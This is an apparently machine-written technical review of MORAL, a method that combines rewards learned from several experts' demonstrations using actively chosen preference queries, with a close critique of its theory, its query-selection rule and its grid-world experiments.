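Suppose the agent stands between two doors. Behind the right-hand door it can earn 10 points on the helper's reward or 10 on the cleaner's, but it has time for only one. Behind the left-hand door it can earn 7 on both. The right-hand door has a value of 10 under each expert's policy, because each policy would spend all the time on its own reward. Averaging these values gives 10 for the right-hand door and 7 for the left, so the agent goes right, where it can average only 5 across the two rewards. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) calls this kind of combination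 optimistic, since it assumes that the agent can achieve the best return on both rewards at once.

Haarnoja and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the shortcut can lose, which depends on how far the two policies differ. They also used the shortcut successfully on a real robot arm, combining a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle. Those two skills conflict only occasionally, but MORAL is meant for experts who often want different things, and the shortcut is least reliable when they do. Training on the summed reward avoids this problem because the agent learns what it can achieve on both rewards together.

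### Adding a primary reward

In the delivery task, the reward vector also includes the hand-written primary reward, which has its own weight w_P. If the experts' weights still add up to 1, the proof above goes through with one extra term, and the agent maximizes

w_P × (expected primary return) − Σᵢ wᵢ KL(p_π ‖ pᵢ)

The experts' rewards now act as a regularizer, a penalty that keeps the agent from straying too far from the experts' behavior while it tries to deliver packages. The best distribution is the earlier product multiplied by exp(w_P × primary return).

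In the one-step example, suppose that cleaning completes a delivery and the other two options don't. If the delivery is worth 1 after weighting, the probability of cleaning rises from 0.18 to 0.37. If it is worth 3, the probability rises to 0.81, despite expert 1's strong aversion to cleaning. The experts' rewards can make an action less likely, but a large enough primary reward will always outweigh them.

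The hand-written reward gives a point per delivery and doesn't penalize the agent for breaking vases on the way. Peschl notes that the safety result therefore doesn't directly apply to an agent with a primary reward. In principle, one could check whether the hand-written reward's distribution also makes broken vases unlikely. In practice, the only way to find out what a reward function encourages is to train an agent on it, whereas one can inspect demonstrations directly.

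The idea of using demonstrations as a regularizer came before the rest of MORAL. In a two-page paper, Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined a primary reward with a single reward learned from demonstrations. The task was an early version of the warehouse fire, with workers who wander about at random and a goal tile in place of the fire extinguisher. Ten human demonstrations showed how to pick up the workers and ignored the tile. The agent maximized

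λ(f − log π) + (1 − λ)r₀

where r₀ is the primary reward and f the learned one. Dividing by 1 − λ shows that this is the primary reward minus λ/(1 − λ) times a KL divergence. At λ = 0.1, the agent gives up 0.11 units of primary reward to reduce the divergence by one unit. With this setting it both rescued workers and spent time on the tile, after a million steps of training.

The demonstrators did not have to know how to do the agent's main job, an advantage that MORAL retains. However, Peschl chose λ by hand and trained a separate agent for each value. Peschl also assumed that all demonstrations followed the same norms, and left conflicting norms to future work. The agent pursued its main goal while AIRL was still learning f, so the discriminator was comparing the demonstrations with an agent that wasn't only trying to imitate them. MORAL instead finishes learning each reward before it combines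 any of them.

The same mathematics has since appeared in work on language models. Developers who fine-tune a model on human feedback usually penalize its KL divergence from a reference model, so that it doesn't start producing nonsense. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers a weighted sum of such penalties, one for each of several reference models. The solution is again a weighted product of the references' probabilities, multiplied by the exponential of the reward. The paper presents this as the first exact solution to the language-model problem, though Peschl had used the version without a reward four years earlier.

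Previous work on language models relied on an approximation. In the one-step example without a primary reward, this approximation would give the compromise a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.64.

### How closely the experiments match the theorem

The agent that Peschl and colleagues trained solves a slightly different problem from the one in Theorem 3.1. The theorem assumes that the weights add up to 1, but the prior doesn't enforce this. Before any queries, the average weights add up to 0.85 with two rewards and 1.13 with three. The theorem also gives the entropy bonus a coefficient of 1, while the experiments used 0.25. Finally, MORAL normalizes each learned reward by dividing it by a constant dᵢ, the size of the imitation policy's return.

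In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying the whole reward by a constant changes nothing about the best policy. With an entropy bonus, it changes how random that policy is. Leaving the primary reward aside, an agent that solved the modified problem exactly would still follow a product of the experts' distributions, but with different exponents:

p*(τ) ∝ p₁(τ)^e₁ × p₂(τ)^e₂ × …, where eᵢ = wᵢ / (0.25 dᵢ)

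If the exponents add up to more than 1, the agent concentrates on its most likely trajectories more than the theorem implies. In the one-step example with weights of 0.5 and no normalization, reducing the entropy coefficient from 1 to 0.25 raises both exponents from 0.5 to 2 and the probability of the compromise from 0.64 to 0.99. If the exponents add up to 0.5, the probability of the compromise is 0.49.

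Normalization also changes the balance between the experts. In the previous section's example, a predictable expert had a divisor of 3.8 and a less predictable one had a divisor of 38. If both have the prior's average weight of 0.42, their exponents are 0.45 and 0.045, and the agent behaves as if the first expert had 91 per cent of the weight. The learned weights therefore don't measure each expert's share of influence. The person answering queries can still correct the imbalance, because they judge trajectories without seeing the weights.

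None of this changes the basic character of the compromise, and the theorem is still a good guide to which behaviour a weighted sum favours. The claim that MORAL finds a Pareto-optimal policy is less well supported, because maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights guarantees a Pareto-optimal result only without an entropy bonus.

In the one-step example, the theorem's policy gets an average of −1.66 on each expert's own reward, because it sometimes picks an option that one of them scores very low. Always taking the compromise gets −1.20 from each, so it dominates the theorem's policy. With an entropy coefficient of 0.25, the score is −1.22. The theorem holds for a coefficient of 1 and Pareto optimality for a coefficient of 0, and the experiments use values in between. The low coefficient is probably the better choice in practice, since a little randomness barely lowers each expert's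 score here.

More seriously, any such optimality is relative to the learned rewards. If the cleaner's learned reward also favors standing in a certain corner, a policy that spends time there can be Pareto-optimal under the learned rewards even though another policy helps more people and cleans more tiles. Peschl acknowledges that errors in the learned rewards may accumulate in this way, and tests for this by comparing MORAL with agents trained on the true rewards. PPO may also fail to find the best policy even for the rewards it is given, because it improves a policy in small steps and can stop at one that no small step improves.

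## How does the learner choose which comparison to ask for?

Every answer takes a person's time, and the learner would learn almost nothing from many questions. For example, anyone who values helping people or cleaning tiles will pick a run that does more of both, so their answer reveals little about how they weigh the two. To find better questions, MORAL uses a rule called volume removal. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the rule for robots whose users find it hard to demonstrate what they want. In a simulated driving task, the paper's method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries.

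### Updating the weights

The learner starts from the prior p(w). After n answers, the posterior is

p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × … × P(answer n | w)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the total is 1. Each P is the Bradley–Terry probability that someone with weights w would give that answer. If Δ is the first run's reward vector minus the second's, the first run wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−w · Δ)).

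Suppose only three sets of weights on helping and cleaning are possible, and all three are equally likely. In one query, the first run scores 2 more than the second on helping and 2 less on cleaning, so Δ is (2, −2). The person picks the first run.

| Weights (helping, cleaning) | Chance of picking the first run | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
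| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The average weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.75, 0.25).

In practice infinitely many weights are possible, and the posterior has no convenient formula. MORAL therefore samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of weights in proportion to its probability. At each step, the walk proposes a nearby set of weights at random. It moves there if the posterior is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. In the example, it would always accept a step from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), and would accept the reverse step 57 per cent of the time. Because the walk uses only this ratio, MORAL doesn't need to calculate the rescaling constant. It then averages the visited weights to get the reward for training, and uses the same sample to score possible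 queries.

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) limits the length of the weight vector w to 1, as MORAL's prior does, because w and 2w lead to the same preferences. But the length also reflects how consistently the person answers. If someone contradicts themselves on similar queries, the posterior shifts towards weights that give the compared runs nearly equal rewards, including very short weight vectors. In MORAL, short weight vectors shrink the combined reward relative to the entropy bonus, so a person who answers erratically will tend to get an agent that acts more randomly.

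### Volume removal

"Volume" here means the total probability of all the weights before rescaling. It starts at 1. When the first run wins, the update multiplies the probability of each set of weights by P(first wins | w), and the total falls by the average of 1 − P(first wins | w). The learner doesn't know which answer it will get, so it scores a query by the smaller of the two possible reductions:

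score = min( E[1 − P(first wins | w)], E[1 − P(second wins | w)] )

E is the average over the current distribution of weights. For the pair that differs by (2, −2), the first run's average chance of winning is (0.88 + 0.50 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.50. Either answer removes half the volume, and the score is 0.50.

Another pair differs by (2, 1), so the first run is better on both rewards. Its chances of winning are 0.88, 0.82 and 0.73, which average 0.81. The expected answer removes only 0.19, which is the pair's score, and would leave the three probabilities at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, almost where they started.

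The rule picks the best query for now, without planning ahead. Bıyık and Sadigh prove that a learner using it to ask one question at a time removes 95 per cent of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, with at most about three times as many queries. The proof ignores errors from sampling the weights and from searching for the best query.

### Why MORAL compares only the agent's current runs

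Sadigh and colleagues construct their queries from scratch. They know the equations that govern how the car moves, so an optimizer can search over the starting position, the behaviour of other cars and two complete sequences of actions for the pair with the highest score. MORAL has no such equations, so the only way to obtain a trajectory is to run an agent, and searching over all possible action sequences is infeasible.

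Peschl and colleagues therefore put the search inside the training loop. PPO needs batches of the agent's trajectories anyway, so the learner scores pairs from those batches with almost no extra computation. This also keeps the questions relevant to what the agent can currently do. Once it can help eight people in a run, there is little point in asking someone to compare two runs in which it bumps into walls.

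Under this restriction, the best pair in a few batches may not be very good, and Bıyık and Sadigh's guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that every query is available at every round. Two runs of the same policy may also differ mainly by luck. If people happened to stand closer to the agent in one run, that run may score higher on both rewards, as in the (2, 1) pair. The runs also become more alike as the policy becomes less random.

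*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) avoids the restriction by training a single policy before asking the user for comparisons. The policy takes the weights as an input and is trained on random weights, so it can produce behaviour for any of them. For a robot that searches a simulated house, the learner can ask the user to compare a cautious run with a hurried one, whatever weights it currently considers likely. It can also show groups of runs, with one set of weights for each group, which reduces the effect of luck in any single run. In the paper's human evaluation, comparing groups was 17.8 per cent more effective than comparing single runs, though the user has more runs to watch per answer. However, the reward functions were known in advance, and a policy for all weights may be harder to train than MORAL's policy for one estimate at a time.

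MORAL is also inconvenient for the person answering, who has to come back for each question after another spell of training. Bıyık and Sadigh study batches of queries to avoid a related problem, which is that the person has to wait while the computer works out the next question. The ten highest-scoring pairs would often be ten versions of the same question, so one of their methods starts with a larger set of high-scoring pairs, repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs, and drops the less informative of the two until ten remain. MORAL could do the same and let someone answer ten questions in one sitting, but the learner would have to choose all ten before it had any of the answers.

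### Identical runs get the highest score

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that volume removal can give its highest score to a query from which the learner learns nothing. Suppose the two runs in a query are identical. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, every expert picks the first with probability 0.5, whatever their weights. The query therefore scores 0.50, the highest score possible. But either answer halves the probability of every set of weights, so the posterior is unchanged after rescaling.

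The volume removal score depends only on how unpredictable the answer is on average, so it doesn't distinguish uncertainty about a person's weights from that person's inability to tell the options apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. With volume removal, the robot splits the range in half and asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. They argue that the method has worked in practice only because its optimizers tend to get stuck before reaching the useless optimum.

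MORAL's random search is unlikely to find two identical runs early in training, but nearly identical pairs should become common as the agent's behavior becomes more consistent. In the example, a pair that differs by (0.1, −0.1) also scores 0.50, so it would be chosen over a pair that differs by (2, −1.8), which scores 0.48.

Bıyık and colleagues propose to maximize information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

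H is entropy, measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(answer) measures how unpredictable the answer is given what the learner currently knows. H(answer | w) measures how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the person's weights. A good query has a high H(answer) and a low H(answer | w), so the learner can't guess the answer but the person finds it easy. For identical runs, both entropies are 1 bit and the gain is zero. For the (2, −2) pair, they are 1 and 0.68 bits, so the gain is about 0.32 bits.

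In simulations of four robot tasks, with 100 randomly drawn sets of weights, information gain let the learner find the weights faster than volume removal did in every task. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

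These studies are small, but the theoretical argument is strong and the two rules take about the same amount of computation. However, the tasks used hand-written features, such as a car's distance from other cars. A learned reward might differ greatly between two runs that look the same to a person, for instance because of shaping. The formula would then classify the query as easy when the person is only guessing.

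Bıyık and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. The learner subtracts a penalty for asking each query from the query's information gain, and stops once every query has a negative net value. They prove that this rule is optimal, assuming that no better query will turn up later. That assumption may not hold in MORAL, because an agent that has just learned to clean can produce comparisons that were not available a million steps earlier.

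### Which likelihood does MORAL use?

It isn't clear that the flaw affected MORAL's experiments. Peschl and colleagues define both the posterior and the volume score with the Bradley–Terry formula. In an appendix, however, they replace it with a simpler expression when they sample from the posterior:

min(1, exp(w · Δ))

where Δ is now the preferred run's reward vector minus the other's. Bıyık and Sadigh use the same expression to speed up sampling. It treats every set of weights that agrees with the answer as fully compatible with it, and reduces the probability only of those that disagree. If the first run of the (2, −2) pair wins, the probabilities become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the average weights are (0.70, 0.30) instead of (0.75, 0.25). For a single answer, the two expressions never differ by more than a factor of two.

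The choice matters much more for the volume score. If the runs are identical, the simpler expression equals 1 for every set of weights, so neither answer removes anything. The table compares the scores for the three equally likely sets of weights.

| Difference between the runs | Volume score, Bradley–Terry | Volume score, simpler expression | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
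| (2, −1.8) | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| (2, 1) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With the simpler expression, volume removal ranks these pairs much as information gain does. The appendix doesn't specify which expression the experiments used for the score. If it was the Bradley–Terry formula, MORAL may have used some of its queries on near-ties, and switching to information gain would be an easy improvement.

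### Does choosing the queries help?

In 2022, Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL's chosen queries with random ones and found that the chosen queries brought the agent closer to the preferences it was supposed to learn. Replacing up to 30% of the answers with random ones made the agent match those preferences less closely. They present these results in a graph without exact numbers, so it is hard to say how many queries the selection rule saves.

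A random answer is right half the time, so a rate of 0.3 means that about 15 per cent of answers are wrong. The Bradley–Terry formula already predicts a similar error rate when the runs' weighted returns are close. For example, it predicts that someone with weights of (1, 0) would pick the run with the lower weighted return from the (2, −2) pair 12 per cent of the time. The predicted error rate is much lower when the weighted returns are far apart, so robustness to noise also depends on how the rewards are normalized.

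In 2026, Adikari and colleagues found less benefit from choosing queries. LEMUR normally picks pairs at random. When they instead selected the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large, in one simulated running task, the agent did consistently but only slightly better. Clip length mattered more. With 300 queries per expert, agents trained on comparisons of 50-step clips ended up ahead of those trained on 35-step clips or single steps. MORAL already shows complete runs rather than clips. Flipping up to 15 per cent of the answers did fairly little damage.

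The two results are compatible because the two methods use the answers differently. LEMUR uses them to train the rewards, with between 260 and 5,200 queries per expert. When a whole reward function is unknown, almost any comparison provides some information about it. MORAL has to estimate only one weight for each reward, and a large share of random pairs may resemble the (2, 1) pair, which provides almost no information about the weights. LEMUR's sampler may also not have been very good. If it measured only how uncertain the predicted answer was, it had the same weakness as volume removal and would have favoured pairs that are simply hard to tell apart.

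### How many answers are enough?

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, give a theoretical answer. With d objectives, a permitted error of ε in the weights and a permitted failure probability of δ, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

d × log(1/δ) / ε²

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of answers needed, and halving the error quadruples it. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about one and a half times as many answers. The paper also sketches a proof that no algorithm can do better than d/ε² on every problem, where d is the number of objectives and ε is the error, so choosing queries cleverly cannot remove the squared dependence on the error in every case.

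The choice of comparisons can still make a large difference, because the formula leaves out a constant that depends on which pairs the person sees. Suppose there are two weights that add up to 1, and the person values both rewards equally. By a standard approximation, pairs that differ by (2, −2) reduce the typical error in each weight to 0.1 after 25 answers and to 0.05 after 100. Pairs that differ by (1, −1) require 100 and 400 answers to reach the same errors, and pairs that differ by (2, 1) require about 670 to reach 0.1.

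Cherukuri and Lala assume that the differences between runs don't all point in the same direction, which rules out only the extreme case where some trade-off never comes up. They also assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that each run's reward vector is known. In MORAL the reward vectors are estimates, and more answers won't correct the errors in those estimates.

### Choosing whom to ask

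MORAL has one person answer all the queries, and LEMUR asks every expert the same number of queries. With several people available, a learner could also choose whom to ask. If they all have the same priorities and differ only in reliability, the learner can use information gain for this choice too. Bıyık and colleagues show how to estimate a person's consistency along with the weights, and their cost term could reflect the price of each person's time. For someone whose answers respond half as strongly to differences in reward, the (2, −2) pair yields 0.11 bits instead of 0.32, so the more consistent person is worth asking even at nearly three times the price.

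When people disagree about the priorities, the choice of whom to ask affects the weights the learner infers. Suppose one person has weights of (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), and each judges the (2, −2) pair twice, always picking the run their weights favour. If the learner treats all four answers as coming from one person, it ends up 74 per cent sure that the weights are (0.5, 0.5), which neither person holds. If it asks the first person three times and the second only once, the average weight on helping rises to 0.77. Asking one person more questions gives that person more influence over the result, so a learner that asks whoever is most informative will give the most influence to whoever answers most consistently.

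## What did the MORAL experiments show?

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in 2022 in two simulated grid worlds, Emergency and Delivery. In both, after only 25 queries, the agent came close to the preferred trade-off. Programs produced all the demonstrations and answers, so the result was easy to check against a known goal, but the experiments did not test MORAL with people.

### Emergency

The Emergency environment simulates the warehouse fire from Peschl's thesis. Each run places the agent and six lost people at random on a 6 × 6 grid and lasts 75 steps. One corner has a fire extinguisher, and the hand-written primary reward gives 0.1 for every step the agent stands there but nothing for rescuing people.

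The agent had to learn about rescues from 50 demonstrations by a program trained to save as many people as possible. In one example from Peschl, the demonstrator saves everyone within 24 steps and then wanders at random. MORAL combined the reward learned from these demonstrations with the primary reward. A second program answered 25 queries, always picking the run that saved more people or, if the numbers were equal, the run with more time at the extinguisher.

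The agent first learned to save people, then spent more and more time at the extinguisher. It ended up close to the best trade-off that Peschl and colleagues found by training separate agents with hand-picked weights. With 10 queries it still saved everyone consistently, but spent less time at the extinguisher. Emergency had only one demonstrator, so it tests whether MORAL can combine a learned reward with a hand-written one, but not how MORAL handles experts who disagree.

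### Comparison with learning from preferences alone

The main baseline was deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (Christiano et al., 2017), which fits a single reward network to pairwise comparisons and trains the agent on that reward. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three repetitions in Emergency.

| | MORAL | Preferences alone |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 ± 0.13 | 5.62 ± 0.17 |
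| Steps at the extinguisher, out of 75 | 40.08 ± 2.9 | 12.32 ± 3.0 |
| Queries | 25 | 1,000 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | none |
| Sees the primary reward | yes | no |

The two agents saved almost the same number of people, but MORAL used a fortieth as many queries and spent more than three times as long at the extinguisher. In a small trial of LEMUR, Adikari and colleagues each answered 200 queries in under 30 minutes, or about nine seconds per query. At that rate, 25 queries take less than four minutes and 1,000 take two and a half hours.

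However, the comparison is uneven, as the last two rows of the table show. MORAL started with a reward for standing at the extinguisher and with demonstrations of how to save people, so its queries only had to determine how to weigh the two. The rival method had to learn from comparisons alone that people and the extinguisher mattered at all. Peschl acknowledges this and advises readers to interpret the comparison with care.

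Peschl also left out the ensemble of reward networks that the original method uses to choose its queries, because it had sometimes hurt performance in the 2017 paper's experiments. The rival method had an entropy coefficient of 1, against 0.25 for MORAL, because it needed to explore more to learn an accurate reward. Depending on the scale of the learned reward, this may have made its final policy more random, which would hurt performance in Emergency, where the agent must stay in one cell for dozens of steps.

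Peschl has a different explanation for the rival method's poor score at the extinguisher. During training, the method learned about the extinguisher first and about people later. Peschl suggests that learning to value rescues overwrote what the network had learned about the extinguisher, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The learning curves fit this explanation, but Peschl did not test the rival method with a lower entropy coefficient, so the cause remains uncertain.

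How much training MORAL needed is also unclear. The paper's results table lists 3 million steps for learning the reward and 3 million for training on the combined reward, which together are half the rival method's 12 million. But the paper's text and appendix give 6 million steps for the second stage alone. If that figure is right, MORAL used 9 million steps in total, a quarter fewer than the rival method.

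A fairer test would give the competing method the same information. Peschl and colleagues mention an existing method that pretrains the reward network on demonstrations, but did not include it. They argue that the primary reward would be hard to add because the learned reward keeps changing during training while the primary reward stays fixed. This is a reasonable argument for freezing the learned rewards first, as MORAL does. But without the fairer test, it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the design and how much from the extra information.

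### Delivery

The Delivery environment adds a conflict between objectives, which Emergency lacks. Its 16 × 16 grid contains 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases, all in random positions. The agent makes a delivery, helps a person or cleans a tile by interacting with that cell, which then becomes empty. It breaks a vase by stepping on it. A run lasts 50 steps, which is too few to complete all 12 cells of even one of the three tasks.

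Each of the two experts was a program trained on a hand-written reward. The helper got a point for each person it helped, the cleaner got a point for each tile it cleaned, and both lost a point for each vase they broke. MORAL used 1,000 demonstrations from each expert.

Peschl first left deliveries out and combined only the two learned rewards. The judge wanted people helped and tiles cleaned in a certain ratio, which varied between runs from 1:6 to 6:1. The MORAL agent matched these ratios fairly closely. It also broke almost no vases at any ratio. The judge's answers ignored vases, so the agent had learned to avoid them from the demonstrations alone, in which both experts did so.

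To check for errors in the learned rewards, Peschl trained other agents on hand-written rewards of one point per person and one per tile, with various weights. These agents scored slightly higher than MORAL's but broke considerably more vases. Peschl attributes the gap in scores to the effort MORAL's agents spent avoiding vases. That is plausible, but errors in the learned rewards would also lower MORAL's scores. Adding the vase penalty to the hand-written rewards would have distinguished between these explanations.

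The main experiment added the primary reward. Peschl and colleagues ran MORAL 27 times, once for every combination of 1, 2 and 3 as the judge's desired ratio of people helped, deliveries made and tiles cleaned, though 1:1:1, 2:2:2 and 3:3:3 are the same ratio. In one run that Peschl describes, the desired ratio was 1:2:3, and the agent helped about three people, made about five deliveries and cleaned about seven tiles.

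The primary reward does not depend on vases, and the agents broke more of them as the weight on deliveries increased, up to an average of about 0.8 per run. Some policies still made a fair number of deliveries while breaking few vases. The paper describes the 27 policies as mostly non-dominated and takes this as a sign that MORAL recovers much of the convex coverage set. The thesis describes a substantial number of them as Pareto-dominated and counts this in MORAL's favour, which may be a writing error.

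### A score that ignores how much gets done

Both the judge in Delivery and the final evaluation use the same score. It divides the numbers of deliveries, people and tiles by their total to get three shares, s, and compares these with the desired shares, m:

KL(s ‖ m) = Σᵢ sᵢ log(sᵢ / mᵢ)

The judge picks whichever of two runs has the lower score, and the best score is 0. Because every task has 12 targets and no agent can finish them all, Peschl argues that for each ratio, some Pareto-optimal policy can match it exactly.

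If the desired ratio is 3:1:1, a run with three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned scores 0, and so does a run with twice as many of each. An agent could therefore match the preferences perfectly while wasting half its time. Because the score doesn't measure efficiency, the claim that MORAL's policies are good as well as balanced depends on the raw counts and on the comparison with hand-written rewards.

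The judge can even prefer a run that does less of all three tasks, which no one who values all three would do. A run with six deliveries, three people helped and two tiles cleaned scores 0.015, so the judge would reject it in favour of the run with three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned.

MORAL's low scores are also less impressive than they look. Its policies scored between about 0.005 and 0.04, and Peschl and colleagues describe most of them as near zero. But an agent that ignored the preferences and always did equal amounts of each task would average only 0.066 over the 27 runs. Peschl puts the average for agents trained on 50 random queries at around 0.045, so those agents had learned rather little. MORAL clearly did respond to the preferences, and the raw counts show a wide range of trade-offs.

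### The judges don't fit MORAL's model

MORAL assumes that a judge adds up weighted rewards and usually picks the run with the higher total. Neither judge works like this. Suppose the judge in Delivery wants a ratio of 3:1:1, and consider runs with these numbers of deliveries, people and tiles:

- Run A: 4, 3, 3
- Run B: 6, 2, 2
- Run C: 8, 1, 1

The judge prefers B to both A, which has too few deliveries, and C, which has too many. But going from A to B changes the counts by the same amount as going from B to C: two more deliveries, one person fewer and one tile fewer. With fixed weights, anyone who prefers B to A must also prefer C to B. So what MORAL learns about this judge depends on what the agent was doing when the judge was asked. The answers raise the weight on deliveries if the agent was making too few, and lower it if the agent was making too many.

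This may help MORAL reach the desired ratio, because the answers push the agent towards the target whether it is above or below it. But the learned weights then reflect the sequence of corrections, and they might not reproduce the judge's choices if someone reused them elsewhere.

Volume removal probably protects MORAL from the judge's strangest answers, because it rarely picks pairs in which one run is better at everything. Random queries include more such pairs, so some of the advantage of chosen queries over random ones in Delivery may come from how this judge answers.

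The judge in Emergency departs from the model in another way. If two runs save the same number of people, it always picks the one with more time at the extinguisher, even if the difference is a single step. A step there adds 0.1 to the primary reward, and no weight in MORAL's prior exceeds 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a run with one extra step at most a 52.5 per cent chance of winning. MORAL still performed well, which shows that it can tolerate this mismatch, at least when the judge's choices are always consistent.

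### The rival in Delivery

Peschl and colleagues also trained the rival in Delivery, with 5,000 queries. They couldn't use the same judge, because it ignored vases and the rival had no other way to learn about them. They first trained MORAL and recorded its average deliveries, people helped, tiles cleaned and vases broken. The rival's judge then preferred whichever run had the smaller squared error from these averages.

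The competing method's results shifted roughly in the right direction for each of the three ratios in the paper (3:1:1, 1:3:1 and 1:1:3) but did not match MORAL's. In the last two cases, the method also failed to learn to avoid vases.

This judge makes it almost impossible for the rival method to win. Suppose MORAL averages five deliveries, three people, three tiles and no broken vases. A run with seven, five, five and no broken vases has a squared error of 12. A run with four, two, two and one broken vase has a squared error of 4, so the judge prefers the second run, although it is worse on all four counts. The experiment can show how well the rival method copies MORAL, but not whether it could have found something better.

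The judge may also partly explain why the rival method had trouble with vases. Breaking a vase adds about as much error as being one delivery off target, and the number of deliveries probably varies by more than one from run to run. Peschl and colleagues suspect instead that runs with few broken vases were too rare for the rival method to learn from, and both explanations could be true.

The rival method may also have had less training than MORAL. The appendix lists 12 million steps for the rival and 20 million for MORAL (6 million for each of the two experts' rewards and 8 million for the final agent). Peschl, however, says the rival trained for as many steps as MORAL, including the steps for learning the rewards.

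### A judge who wants broken vases

Peschl and colleagues also tested a hostile judge, which answered every query by preferring the run with more broken vases. They combined the helper's and the cleaner's rewards, without the primary reward. After 25 answers, the agent broke fewer vases than at the start of training, averaged over three repetitions.

Both experts avoided vases, so both learned rewards discourage breaking them. Because the judge's answers can only change how much each reward counts, a hostile judge cannot introduce a goal that neither expert had.

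As Peschl and colleagues note, this protection holds only if every reward in the vector leads to safe behaviour by itself. The primary reward in Delivery doesn't meet this condition, because agents broke more vases when deliveries had more weight. A hostile judge could therefore do some damage by favouring deliveries. The experiment left out the primary reward, the only one that would have made this possible, so it would be worth repeating with all three rewards.

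The protection also depends on the ban on negative weights. Peschl suggests dropping the ban when some of the rewards may be undesirable, but a judge could then reward the agent for breaking vases, which the experts dislike. Even with the ban, a hostile judge can do harm wherever the experts disagree. For example, a judge who always prefers the run in which fewer people got help could shift most of the weight to the cleaner.

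### How far the results can be trusted

The repeated experiments used only three random seeds. Peschl also kept the learned rewards fixed throughout the Delivery experiments and in at least some of the Emergency ones, so the spread between those repetitions reflects the training of the final agent and leaves out differences between AIRL runs. Repeating the whole procedure from the demonstrations onwards would probably produce more variation.

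Using people would add further difficulties, because their demonstrations are less regular than a trained program's and their answers are less consistent. Peschl expects that the simulated preferences made MORAL look better than it would with people, and cites research showing that synthetic demonstrations can affect how well AIRL works. MORAL tolerated some random answers in the tests, but human mistakes are often systematic. For example, someone watching a run might count the people helped and overlook a broken vase.

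No independent group appears to have repeated the grid-world experiments. The closest later test is by Adikari and colleagues, who rebuilt MORAL in 2026 as a baseline for LEMUR. They ran it with five seeds on LEMUR's four control tasks, which include a simulated lunar lander and a one-legged hopping robot. They replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses past experience to learn from fewer steps, and gave MORAL 50 demonstration runs and up to 5,000 queries.

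MORAL did worse than LEMUR on these tasks. It improved early on the lander and the hopper but couldn't sustain the improvement, and on the hopper its returns peaked midway through training and then steadily fell. Adikari and colleagues attribute this to the frozen rewards, which MORAL cannot correct when the agent reaches situations the demonstrations did not cover.

The version of MORAL compared with LEMUR differs from the original in ways that could have hurt it. It learned a reward that depends only on the state, but in most of the tasks one expert cares about energy or effort, which depends on the agent's actions. The policy that imitates the expert also trained for only 200,000 steps, compared with 6 million in Delivery. And MORAL, like the pooling agents, had only one policy, while LEMUR had six. Having only one policy could explain some of the gap between the two methods, but not the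 fall in MORAL's own returns on the hopper.

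## What can a weighted sum of rewards not express, and who sets the weights?

MORAL relies on weighted sums, so it can miss a sensible compromise, like policy D in the first section's table. In a starker case, an agent can choose among three policies with returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on the helper's and the cleaner's rewards. The third is Pareto-optimal, but no weights select it. If the weights sum to 1, it always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

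MORAL's entropy bonus hardly changes this. If the three policies were options in a single decision with equal weights, the agent would choose the (4, 4) policy 16 per cent of the time with an entropy coefficient of 1, and less than 1 per cent of the time with 0.25, the coefficient used in the experiments.

A common reply is that the agent can toss a coin before each run to choose which lopsided policy to follow. Deschamps and colleagues describe such a method. Tossing the coin gives an average return of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both rewards. If randomizing is acceptable and only averages matter, using the weighted sum to reject (4, 4) was correct.

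But each run is still one-sided. Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a delivery company with two large clients. A truck that serves only client A on some days and only client B on others treats them equally on average, but a client who gets nothing today may cancel the contract. They also note that random behaviour may be unacceptable in areas like medicine, where people need firm guarantees.

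The two sides of this argument use different criteria. Suppose R is the return vector of one run, E is the average over runs, and u is a function that turns a vector into a single score. One can maximize u(E[R]), the score of the average, or E[u(R)], the average of the scores. If u is the smaller of the two returns, the coin toss gets 5 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, while (4, 4) gets 4 on both. If u is a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, so a weighted sum cannot express a preference for balance within each run. It would rate the coin toss equal to a policy that achieved (5, 5) every time.

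### Maximin

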